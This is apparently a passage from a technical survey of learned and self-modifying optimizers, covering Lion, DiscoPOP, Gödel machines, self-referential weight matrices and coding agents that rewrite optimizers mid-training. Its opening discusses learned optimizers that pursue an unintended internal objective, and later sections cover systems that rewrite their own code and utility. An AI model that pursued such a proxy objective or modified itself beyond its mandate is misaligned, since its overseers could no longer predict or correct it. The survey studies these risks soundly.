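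The argument has two steps. First, when tasks are too varied to store a response to each, a network that works out its responses by search may score better, so training could favour it. Second, training can shape a system's objective only through its behaviour. Suppose the exit is always in the top right corner of the training mazes. An agent that plans routes to the exit and one that plans routes to the corner would earn the same reward. If the exit were then moved, the second agent would navigate skilfully to the wrong place, which could be worse than the clumsy failure of an agent that had only memorised its turns.

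Whether in-context learners are learned optimizers depends on what counts as search. They learn new tasks with fixed weights, so training has given them a learning algorithm, and Hubinger and colleagues classify learning algorithms as optimizers. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction, in which attention layers take gradient steps on a squared error, fits this description well.

However, learning from experience does not require search. The LSTM of Younger and colleagues identified which of 16 functions it was seeing, and some of the Transformers that Gibson and colleagues examined counted transitions between states. Neither method requires trying candidate solutions and comparing their scores. Even a network that does run gradient descent on a squared error may have the same objective that the outer loop trained it for, in which case it would support the first step of the argument but not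 the second.

To test the second step, an experiment would have to separate reward from whatever usually accompanies it and observe which one an agent with fixed weights pursues. Luo's audit of Disco103 moved the reward during training, but the agents' weights were still changing, so the agents' recovery is not evidence about an objective inside the network.

Unintended strategies can also arise without an internal objective. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment, each agent's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting. Such an agent cannot search or plan, but the outer loop was enough to make it give up immediate reward for later reward. Developers who checked only for internal search would have missed this behaviour.

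## Can automated search yield rules that people can read?

Safeguards and statistical bounds make it less important to understand a learned rule. Another option is to search for symbolic rules, which are update rules written as short formulas or programs that people can read, whether a person or a computer found them. SGD and Adam are symbolic rules, and an automated search can look for others by trying many formulas and keeping those that train models well.

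The outer loop cannot use a meta-gradient here because changes such as replacing a square root with a logarithm are discrete. It has to propose whole programs and test each one by training models with it.

### Searching over programs

In 2017 Bello and colleagues built formulas this way with Neural Optimizer Search, which combined ingredients such as the gradient and its running average. In 2020 Real and colleagues used AutoML-Zero to search over every part of a learning algorithm, but tested the results only on toy tasks. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, point out that Neural Optimizer Search limited the size of its formulas and could not change how momentum accumulates. In their tests, two of its rules trained a small vision Transformer to 77.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9 per cent for AdamW.

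Chen and colleagues' own search produced Lion. Each candidate is a program that receives the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two variables for storing history, and outputs an update. Every line applies one of 45 mathematical functions. Good programs are so rare that the best of more than two million random ones was still clearly worse than AdamW. The search therefore started from 1,000 copies of AdamW. It repeatedly picked two programs at random, copied the better one, inserted, deleted or altered a line in the copy, and replaced the oldest program with the result.

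Testing a program meant training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten did the same thing as an earlier one, and the software skipped those. The whole project took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's meta-training if we ignore differences between chips.

The programs tended to overfit, improving on these small tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times as large. In half of 50 searches, this began early. To counter it, Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline. Lion's success on large models is therefore partly due to selection on larger models, not only to its being a formula.

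### From the winning program to Lion

In Chen and colleagues' work, about 70 per cent of a program's lines had no effect by the end of a search. Software could delete these lines automatically, and people simplified the rest by hand. The winning program still clipped the gradient, took its arcsine and computed a hyperbolic cosine whose value the next step overwrote. The researchers removed all three steps after finding that doing so did not reduce quality. Three other lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which leaves only its sign.

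The program also kept two averages, $m$ and $v$:

$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m .$$

Substituting the first into the second gives $v \leftarrow 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$, so one stored average is enough. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99. This shortens the average's memory from about 330 steps to 100, so Lion is not quite the rule that the search found. The final version is

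$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\big(\mathrm{sign}(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t ,$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.99$ and weight decay $\lambda$.

Lion's unusual part is its separate momentum step. In the update, the current gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the previous one only $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. Lion's momentum therefore averages over about a hundred steps, but the update still responds quickly to the latest gradient. When Chen and colleagues used the same constant for the update and the momentum, accuracy on the small vision Transformer fell from 79.5 per cent to 78.2, which is below AdamW's.

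### What the formula reveals

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly $\alpha$ at every step. Adam usually moves weights by less than its own $\alpha$, so Lion needs a smaller learning rate. In three set-ups that Chen and colleagues list, Lion's learning rate is a tenth of the usual one, and the weight decay is ten times as large to compensate. Lion's steps also don't shrink near a minimum, so the learning rate has to fall toward the end of a run. Rescaling the gradients doesn't change Lion's steps, so Lion doesn't need Adam's corrections for starting its averages at zero. Lion also stores one average per parameter, compared with Adam's two.

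We can work out a failure of Lion in the same way. In the problem that Reddi and colleagues used to show that Adam can fail, suppose the slopes are $C = 2.2$, $-1$ and $-1$, so $x$ should fall to $-1$. Lion's momentum settles near the average slope, about 0.07, and never rises above 0.08. On the steps with slope $-1$, the quantity inside the sign function is therefore at most $0.9 \times 0.08 - 0.1$, which is negative. Lion takes two steps in the wrong direction for each step in the right one, and ends at $x = 1$. At its default settings, it fails this way for any $C$ between 2 and about 2.3, a far wider range than the one in which Adam fails at its defaults.

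The sign function causes this problem because it discards most of the information about how steep a slope is. Large batches reduce the problem by averaging rare, steep gradients with ordinary ones. This may partly explain why Lion worked best with batches of 4,096 images in one test, while AdamW worked best with 256.

### How Lion has fared

Lion's advantage in the original tests was largest on vision Transformers. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of an 87-million-parameter model from 75.5 per cent to 77.4. With strong data augmentation, the gain was smaller, from 80.1 to 80.8. On ResNet-50 the difference was 0.1 points. In image generation, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in less than half the steps. On language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, although Lion did slightly better on downstream tasks.

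The 2025 benchmark by Wen, Hall and colleagues, in which Lion roughly matched a well-tuned AdamW on language models, agrees with that last result. Lion does save memory, but Muon also stores only one average per parameter and was faster than Lion in the same benchmark. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, notes that the sign function's sudden jump can prevent convergence in some models. Because the sign function is a single symbol in Lion's formula, it is easy to replace, and the survey describes a variant that uses the arctangent instead, which changes smoothly.

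*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a later search that also found sign-based updates, but combined them with Adam-style terms. The resulting rule has decay rates of 0.855 and 0.936, so even its longer average covers only about 16 steps. The search scored rules on 500-step runs, and such short averages may not suit longer training. Short-horizon bias can affect the constants in a formula as well as the weights of a neural-network optimizer.

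### Learning a network, then writing down the formula

Evolving formulas directly is slow, so some researchers let a neural network find the rule and then look for a formula that does the same. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, did this for a part of PPO. With $\rho$ for the new probability of an action divided by the old one and $\hat A$ for its estimated advantage, PPO can be written as maximising the average of

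$$\rho \hat A - f(\rho, \hat A),$$

where the penalty $f$ cancels any gain from moving $\rho$ outside the clipping range. *Mirror Learning* (2022) supplies a theory of such penalties. If $f$ is never negative, and is zero and flat at $\rho = 1$, each update is guaranteed not to make the policy worse. This assumes exact maximisation with true advantages, which deep reinforcement learning only approximates.

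Lu, Kuba and colleagues replaced $f$ with a network of 128 hidden units, built so that it always meets these conditions and starts out close to PPO's penalty. They meta-trained it with evolution strategies on a single task, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run. The meta-training took two days on four GPUs. The resulting rule beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots they tried. An attempt to learn the penalty from scratch used 350 chips for two days and did much worse.

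The network has only two underlying inputs, $\rho$ and $\hat A$, so its whole behaviour fits on one heat map. Lu, Kuba and colleagues saw two consistent features there and wrote them as a formula:

$$f = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u - 2\tanh(u/2)\big), \quad u = (\rho-1)\hat A & \text{if } \hat A \ge 0,\\[2pt] \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w - 0.6\tanh(w/0.6)\big), \quad w = \hat A\log\rho & \text{if } \hat A < 0. \end{cases}$$

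The first line makes the agent cautious about actions that look very good. PPO's clipping abruptly removes the incentive to make such an action more likely, but the new formula reduces it gradually, as $\hat A/\cosh^2\big((\rho-1)\hat A/2\big)$. At $\rho = 2$, the incentive is 0.79 for an advantage of 1 but only 0.54 for an advantage of 3, because an advantage that large may well be an estimation error. The second line keeps the agent from giving up on an action too soon. With $\hat A = -1$, the rule lowers the action's probability to about 0.56 of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further.

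Both features keep the policy more varied, so the agent explores more. The formula takes two lines of code. It matched the network's performance and beat PPO while using settings chosen for PPO. The heat map also showed sharp spikes near $\rho = 1$, but adding them to the formula did not improve it, and Lu, Kuba and colleagues think the network's design produced them.

### Letting software find the formula

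Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, automated the second stage, which they call symbolic distillation. They first meta-trained an LSTM optimizer of the kind that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced and recorded its inputs and outputs during training runs. An evolutionary search then looked for a formula that reproduced the outputs from the latest 20 gradients. Because this only requires fitting recorded data, the search doesn't have to train a model for every candidate. One of the formulas it found is

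$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)}\Big(\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\Big).$$

The complementary error function erfc lies between 0 and 2, so the large bracket lies between $-1$ and 1 and limits the step as gradient clipping does. The factor in front is a learning-rate schedule. If $t$ counts steps, this factor shrinks about 40-fold between step 1 and step 100, which would probably suit only short runs. The sum is a form of momentum that limits the influence of each past gradient, since tanh never exceeds 1. These features are far easier to see in the formula than in the LSTM's weights, although the 20 constants $c_i$ are as hard to explain as any network weight.

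Zheng and colleagues report that a tunable symbolic rule, meta-trained on ResNet-50, beat hand-designed optimizers on the larger ResNet-152. But the method works poorly when a rule has many inputs. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 20-step window of LPG's 19 inputs would require 380 variables, too many for the search to handle. When they tried to distil the learned optimizer OPEN, the resulting formulas had almost constant output, even though they left out history.

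### Language models as inventors of rules

A language model can propose sensible changes to a program, whereas random changes usually break it. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to invent loss functions for preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Let $z$ be how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises $\log(1+e^{-z})$. GPT-4 wrote each new loss as code. The researchers' software then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with that loss and gave GPT-4 the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, before GPT-4 proposed the next loss.

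After about 100 proposals, Lu, Chan and colleagues tested the best ones on other tasks. The table shows four losses, two of them labelled with the paper's abbreviations. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own answers (AlpacaEval) or to human summaries.

| Loss | MT-Bench (search score) | AlpacaEval | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.89 | 11.2 | 88.3 |
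| DBAQL | 7.98 | 10.7 | 84.7 |
| PADLL | 7.94 | 14.1 | 88.5 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 13.2 | 87.6 |

DBAQL, which won the search, did worse than DPO on both other tests, so selecting on one benchmark again led to overfitting. Lu, Chan and colleagues singled out DiscoPOP partly because of its results on these tests, so those results are weaker evidence for DiscoPOP. AlpacaEval used different questions but the same trained models. Only the summarization test required training on a new task, and DiscoPOP did no better than DPO on it. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a stricter approach, which learns a loss on simulated robots and then applies it to language models.

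DiscoPOP blends two losses, with $\sigma$ for the sigmoid:

$$f(z) = \big(1-\sigma(z/0.05)\big)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/0.05)\,e^{-z}.$$

Training starts at $z = 0$, where this function slopes upwards (its derivative is about 0.78, against $-0.5$ for DPO). Minimising it therefore initially makes the model favour the *rejected* answer, and training can get stuck in a local minimum at about $z = -0.12$. This fits a result from Lu, Chan and colleagues, who trained a model to write positive film reviews. With $\beta = 0.01$, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones. The search had used only $\beta = 0.05$.

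### Evolving whole algorithms

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had language models write and recombine complete reinforcement learning update rules, not just loss functions. To encourage novelty, they banned standard mechanisms, including bootstrapped value functions. They tested each candidate by training agents on five tasks with five random seeds, and a ten-generation search took about 300 hours on four GPUs. Rules from GPT-5.2 reached a normalised score of 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for rules from Claude 4.5 Opus.

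The two best rules learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead in it. CG-FPD samples sequences of actions, scores them with the learned model, and trains the policy to imitate the first action of the high-scoring sequences. DF-CWP-CP adjusts the policy by backpropagating through futures predicted by the learned model. The table gives average returns on the five tasks that the search had not used. SAC is a widely used hand-crafted rule for continuous control.

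| Unseen task | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

The evolved rules won clearly on Swimmer and lost badly on Walker2d. These scores overstate how well the rules work, because Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' internal settings even for the unseen tasks. They also scored every method at its best point in training, and the evolved rules' performance had often dropped by the end.

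The ban makes the rules look newer than they are. The prompt also excluded imitation learning and the cross-entropy method, a standard way of refining samples towards high scores, yet CG-FPD relies on both. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their search recombined known mechanisms and did not find fundamentally new ones.

Better tests of such systems have to hide the final tasks from them. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen for this purpose. It generates problems in which an AI agent develops, say, a loss function on some datasets, and then scores the result on datasets that the agent has never seen. A subject area with $m$ replaceable components, $d$ datasets and $b$ variants of the codebase yields

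$$6\,b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

problems. Six components, four datasets and two variants already give 37,800, though many of these differ very little. Algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the visible ones. When the researchers tuned an agent's instructions on a larger number of generated problems, the agent did better, even in subject areas left out of the tuning.

### Choosing among existing rules

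The most conservative kind of search only chooses among existing rules. Van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, trained a recurrent network to pick an optimizer from a fixed list of gradient-based and gradient-free methods and decide how many iterations to run it before choosing again. At each switch, the new optimizer receives the best solution so far and a suitable step size.

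After training on 100 test functions, the network beat every listed optimizer on 100 unseen functions, except when very few evaluations were allowed. It also did well on kinds of function absent from training. But van der Schelling and colleagues selected the functions and optimizers together so that no single optimizer would dominate, which favours a system that switches between them. People can read every update such a system makes, but not how the network chose it. The system can only take steps that one of its optimizers would take.

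### Does a formula transfer better than a network?

Chen and colleagues suspected that simpler programs are more likely to generalise. Goldie and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning by producing rules of the same kind in several ways, including neural meta-training, symbolic distillation and proposals from OpenAI's language model o3-mini. They meta-trained on the four-legged robot or on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, and then tried the rules on other tasks.

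The language model's formulas for the penalty in PPO did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones. The distilled formulas transferred about as well as the network they came from. Lu, Kuba and colleagues had found much the same with the formula they wrote by hand. The language model's rules for a simple optimizer with eight inputs were best on both training and new tasks. The formula distilled from the MinAtar version of that optimizer failed numerically on new tasks. Goldie and colleagues conclude that turning a network into a formula is unlikely to improve performance.

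The language model's rules probably transferred well because they stayed close to rules that already work on many tasks. Its PPO penalties resembled PPO, and its best replacement for a recurrent version of OPEN was nearly Adam. Its optimizers also used learning rates tuned separately for each task, including the new ones, an advantage the neural rules lacked. Lion fits this explanation too, because its search started from AdamW and its users set the learning rate. So does Celo2, a neural rule that transfers fairly well with a hand-tuned step size and much of Muon built in.

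The main drawback of readable formulas is that they can use fewer inputs. OPEN uses a parameter's depth in the network, the progress of training and whether the neuron it feeds has stopped responding. The language model received descriptions of all these inputs but could not combine them into a working rule, and many of its attempts produced errors. Goldie and colleagues found that neural meta-training was practically the only way to use so many inputs.

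Longer programs can include more mechanisms, but they are harder to reason about. DF-CWP-CP has three predictive models, a confidence estimate for each, two slowly changing copies of the policy and a long list of penalties. One can work out on paper when Lion will fail, but nobody could do that for DF-CWP-CP, even though a programmer can follow every line of it.

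## What changes when the rule can rewrite itself?

Every search in the previous sections ran under a procedure that people had written, such as Adam or an evolutionary loop. Researchers could learn that outer procedure too, but they would then need another procedure to do the learning, and so on without end:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + F_\phi, \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + G_\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + H_\omega, \quad \dots$$

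Each level takes far more computation than the one below it. Meta-training Celo2 once takes 4.5 GPU-hours. Comparing a thousand outer-loop rules on that task would take 4,500 GPU-hours, and comparing a thousand ways of searching for outer-loop rules would take 4.5 million. In practice, people stop after a level or two and write the top-level rule by hand.

A self-referential rule merges the levels. A single program or set of numbers, $x$, both does the task and determines its own changes:

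$$x_{t+1} = x_t + F(x_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is whatever information arrives at step $t$. This ends the regress, but $F$ stays outside the loop, because something has to turn $x$ into a change.

Programmers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they designed languages in which a program could redefine the interpreter that runs it. Another interpreter runs that one, and so on upwards, forming a tower. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computer scientist explains that any real version of this tower needs a top, an interpreter whose internal state no program can inspect.

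A self-referential system also needs a way to reject bad changes, because a faulty change to $x$ can damage the part that makes later changes as well as the model. A faulty step by Adam harms only the model and leaves Adam working as before.

### Keeping the changes that pay off

In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) traces his work on this problem to his 1987 diploma thesis. The thesis applied genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to itself, so the methods for evolving programs also evolved, with further levels above them.

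From 1994 he worked with self-modifying policies. Such a policy is a set of probabilities from which the learner draws its next instructions, and some instructions change the probabilities. The learner has one long run without resets, so it cannot try two versions of itself from the same starting point and has to judge a change by what happens afterwards.

The success-story algorithm makes that judgement. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to step $t$, and let $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_k$ be the times of the changes still in force. The algorithm requires

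$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}.$$

The rate of reward since each surviving change must be higher than the rate since the surviving change before it. If it isn't, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

Suppose a learner changes itself at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and earns total rewards of 100, 180 and 150 in its first three periods of 1,000 steps. At step 3,000, its average reward per step is 0.143 over its whole life, 0.165 since the first change and 0.150 since the second. The algorithm undoes the second change and keeps the first.

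Each check measures reward up to the present, so a change also gets credit for later changes that it made possible. This avoids some of the short-horizon bias that affects learned optimizers. But the test does not isolate the effect of a change, so if the environment starts to give more reward for other reasons, useless changes are kept.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced this test with a proof. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the task, at first with any ordinary method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for a rewrite of the machine's software, together with a proof that

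$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching}),$$

where $u$ is the utility, typically the expected sum of future rewards. When the search finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

The proofs start from axioms that people supply. They describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function, and include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

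Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that waiting for a better one would not be worth more. The right-hand side of the inequality already includes any rewrite the machine might find later, because an unchanged machine would keep searching. If waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false, and consistent axioms would not yield a proof of it. The left-hand side likewise includes everything the new software will do, including its own later rewrites, so a single proof covers every level of the regress.

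The theorem assumes that someone can formally specify the utility function and that the axioms are consistent. For the result to hold in the real world, the axioms must also describe the hardware and the environment correctly. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, and a machine that never finds a proof keeps its first program, however poor.

This restriction is severe for update rules. To replace Adam with Muon, the machine would have to prove that Muon will train the network better. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, and theorists are still working out why plain gradient descent trains networks at the edge of stability. The machine could more easily prove that part of its code computes the same result in half the time.

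The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives each one a share of the time equal to its prior probability. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of $10^{-20}$. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search may need about $10^{23}$ steps, which would take three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber notes that the searcher is optimal up to a constant factor, which in this example is $10^{20}$. He expected the machine to improve its own searcher and reuse earlier proofs, but it can't do either until it has found a first proof.

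Löb's theorem creates a deeper obstacle. Suppose a rewrite would let the machine examine more proofs per second. The faster machine will accept rewrites that the current one never examines, so to show that the change is safe, the current machine must prove that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" only for statements $S$ that it can already prove, so it cannot prove in general that its own proofs lead to true statements.

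Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyzed one formal model of such an agent. Simple ways around the obstacle let the agent put off an important task forever, while stricter ones keep it from justifying rewrites that are clearly safe. This casts doubt on whether proofs exist for the rewrites that matter most, but it doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers what follows once a proof exists.

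In 2013, Steunebrink was building a Gödel machine. He had worked out how to let a program inspect and modify itself while running, but the implementation was unfinished, and he listed Löb's theorem as one possible hurdle. He also warned that after an agent modifies its own software "there may be no way back".

### Networks that change their own weights

Neural versions give up on proof and rely on training. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, revived a design from the early 1990s in which one matrix $W$ produces both the network's output and the changes to $W$. At each step it receives an input $x_t$ and computes

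$$[\,y_t,\ k_t,\ q_t,\ \beta_t\,] = W_{t-1}\,\varphi(x_t),$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(W_{t-1}\varphi(q_t) - W_{t-1}\varphi(k_t)\big)\,\varphi(k_t)^\top .$$

Here $y_t$ is the output, $k_t$ is a key, $q_t$ is a query and $\beta_t$ sets the learning rate. The function $\varphi$ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the rate between 0 and 1. The update moves the matrix's response to the key toward its current response to the query. If $\varphi(k_t)$ has length 1 and $\sigma(\beta_t) = 0.25$, it moves a quarter of the way.

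The rule is self-referential because the update also changes the rows of $W$ that produce $k_t$, $q_t$ and $\beta_t$. After one step, those rows may produce different keys and a different learning rate for the next.

With 64 inputs and 64 outputs, $W$ has 193 rows and 12,352 entries. A layer cannot have a separate output for every one of its own weights, because each output would need several weights of its own. The formula above avoids this by multiplying each number in a list of 193 by each number in a list of 64, which gives a change for every entry. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) show in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that self-referential networks need some such reuse of parameters.

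Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on learning from a few labelled examples and on several reinforcement learning tasks with generated game levels, and reported competitive results. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes a version of the matrix that replaces the attention layers of a Transformer and has four learning rates, one each for the rows that produce the output, the key, the query and the rates themselves.

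Both versions keep the outer loop, in which ordinary gradient descent finds the starting matrix $W_0$, the layer's only trained parameters. The update formula never changes. From the outside, $W_t$ is the memory of an in-context learner, and calling it "weights" doesn't change what the system computes. A tester can therefore hold $W_0$ and the formula fixed and try the whole system on new tasks, as with any learned rule.

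Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to remove the outer loop as well. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, intervenes only by giving better-performing versions of a network more running time. Each version modifies itself as it runs, so most further changes come from the better ones. On bandit problems (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs) and classic control tasks, the network improved both its behaviour and how it modified itself.

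People still choose the measure of performance and the rule that allots running time. This leaves much less hand-crafted than Adam with a meta-gradient does, but it is still a form of selection, so a network that evolves this way might learn to sacrifice immediate reward, as Krueger and colleagues' agents did.

### An optimizer that trains its successor

A learned optimizer can also train another learned optimizer. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) meta-trained an optimizer on a large collection of tasks, with validation loss among the optimizer's inputs. The final test used that optimizer in the outer loop to train new learned optimizers from scratch.

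The paper compares this to a self-hosting compiler, one written in the language it compiles. The comparison fits because an older compiler has to compile the first version, just as some other rule has to train the first optimizer. After that, each generation could train the next. But no optimizer changes while it is in use, so people can test each one before they let it train a successor.

An optimizer in the outer loop has an unusual task because the model it trains is itself an update rule, which may have only a few hundred weights, and the gradients are noisy estimates from whole training runs. VeLO's meta-training tasks included training learned optimizers, which should help with this.

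### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (2025) treats the levels as a design choice. It describes any machine-learning model as a set of nested optimization problems, each compressing its own stream of information. For example, an attention layer compresses the current text, and momentum compresses recent gradients. On this view, an optimizer and a network layer are the same kind of thing, and adding levels should make learners more capable.

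The paper's model, HOPE, combines a part that learns its own update algorithm as it processes text with a chain of memories that update at different frequencies, so some keep information for longer. The paper reports promising results in language modelling, learning from few examples, continual learning and reasoning over long texts.

*VisionHOPE* (2026) describes the first part as having five memories that change together as the input arrives. They store content, generate keys and values, and set the learning rate and how much to retain. When researchers moved this part into image networks, the unconstrained updates caused instability, so they had to add a scheme to control the step size.

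The likely reason is that steps that are too large increase the error, which is also why training diverged on the parabolas. Here that happens once a memory's learning rate $\eta$ exceeds 2 (for a key of length one). If the memories set $\eta$ themselves, and each update changes how they set it, one oversized step can lead to larger ones. Irie and colleagues' sigmoid prevents this particular failure by keeping the rate below 1. In both cases, a hand-written limit that the network cannot change keeps the self-modification stable.

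Nested Learning also does not end the regress, because people decide how many levels there are and how often each one updates. It provides a way to describe the levels and to build more of them.

### A coding agent inside the training run

In the newest approach, a language model edits the optimizer's source code while another network trains. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) use Claude Opus 5.5 for this in *Reactive Optimizers*. Their system, OPAL, has one program that measures the training run, for instance by checking whether successive gradients in a layer point the same way, and another that applies the updates. Every few hundred steps, Claude reads the measurements and may rewrite either program.

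The agent needs no meta-training, because it can already draw on the literature on optimizers. Bai and colleagues mostly tested it on tasks without a tuned recipe. Lower values are better throughout the table. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones.

| Task | Measure | Fixed recipe | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic language model, official recipe | bits per sentence | 83.48 | 81.11 |
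| Amharic language model, tuned learning rate | bits per sentence | 80.89 | 80.73 |
| LightningDiT-XL/1 image generator | FID | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| RAEv2-B image generator | FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

They also trained a 162-million-parameter language model on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz, and on English with a quarter of the usual batch size. In each case, OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the *Modded-NanoGPT* contest. It gained less on the contest's own task, which people have tuned for years.

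The two Amharic rows show that much of the benefit comes from tuning the learning rate. Trying four learning rates improved the official recipe by 2.59 bits, slightly more than OPAL's 2.37. Starting from the tuned recipe, OPAL added only 0.16 bits. The agent mostly did in one run what a person could have done in several, which is very useful to someone who can do only one run.

Some of the agent's edits went beyond tuning. In one run, it found that the entries of the embedding matrix had magnitudes of about 15. At that size, the number format in use can only represent values 0.0625 apart, so rounding would lose a growing share of each update as the learning rate fell. The agent switched only that matrix to a more careful scheme.

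In another experiment, Bai and colleagues inserted four stretches of random images and labels into an image classifier's training data without telling the agent. The first two stretches lowered accuracy by 50 and 66 points. The agent then wrote a filter that holds back batches with an unusually high loss, and tuned it. The third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points and the fourth did not lower it at all, while accuracy under the fixed rules used for comparison still fell by 28 to 76 points each time.

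The log of edits also records mistakes. One agent added a controller that lowered learning rates and removed it at the next decision. It also tried twice to add diagnostics, but they never ran because its answers arrived too late. Another agent raised the momentum as a test and ended the test early when the loss rose. At one point it wrote "My explanation from last time was wrong" and raised every learning rate.

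If training pauses for each of the agent's decisions, a run takes 1.30 to 4.39 times as long. If training continues and the edits take effect later, it takes 1.01 to 1.14 times as long. On the larger image generator, about 100 decisions cost $6.42, compared with roughly $510 for the GPUs. But Bai and colleagues ran most experiments once and a few three times, so it is hard to tell how often a run would go badly.

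OPAL is only partly self-referential. The agent rewrites the rule that trains another network, but its own weights don't change, and it starts every run from the same prompt with no memory of earlier runs.

### Do the later edits help?

In *RSI-Opt*, Lu, Sun and Lin (2026) tested a similar agent more systematically, with three random seeds on nine small tasks. After each round of runs, a second agent also read the results and revised the prompt, written playbook and code library that the first agent would use in the next round.

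Their score is the number of standard deviations by which a run beats the fixed recipe, averaged over tasks. The scores are easy to misread because the standard deviation comes from repeated runs of that recipe. On one task, a drop in error from 0.1700 to 0.1619 counts as 20 standard deviations because the fixed recipe's results hardly varied. On another, a gain of 0.18 points in accuracy counts as about 1.

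The table compares agents that could edit the rule up to 20 times against replays that kept only the first edit. All of them used Opus 5.5.

| Instructions | Edits in force | Three tasks used for evolution | Three unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | first only | 10.72 | 6.35 |
| Fixed prompt | all | 10.48 | 8.71 |
| Evolved | first only | 14.56 | 6.82 |
| Evolved | all | 14.33 | 8.23 |

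On the three tasks in the third column, the edits after the first added nothing, even for agents without accumulated advice, but they did help on the unfamiliar tasks. The evolved instructions helped a lot on the tasks they were evolved on, but slightly lowered Opus 5.5's scores on other tasks. Its score on the unfamiliar tasks peaked at 9.75 after one round of evolution, then fell as the playbook filled with recipes for the three training tasks, which suggests that written advice can overfit as learned weights do.

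The language model behind the agent mattered as much as the instructions. One of the nine tasks, which Bai and colleagues also used, is to train an image classifier on data with 10 per cent wrong labels. The fixed recipe reached 73.8 per cent accuracy. With the fixed prompt, Opus 5.5 averaged 78.7, close to Bai and colleagues' 78.6, but with a standard deviation of 3.5. GPT-6.1 averaged 73.3 and GPT-5.5 72.5, both below the recipe they were meant to improve. With the evolved instructions, all three models beat the recipe.

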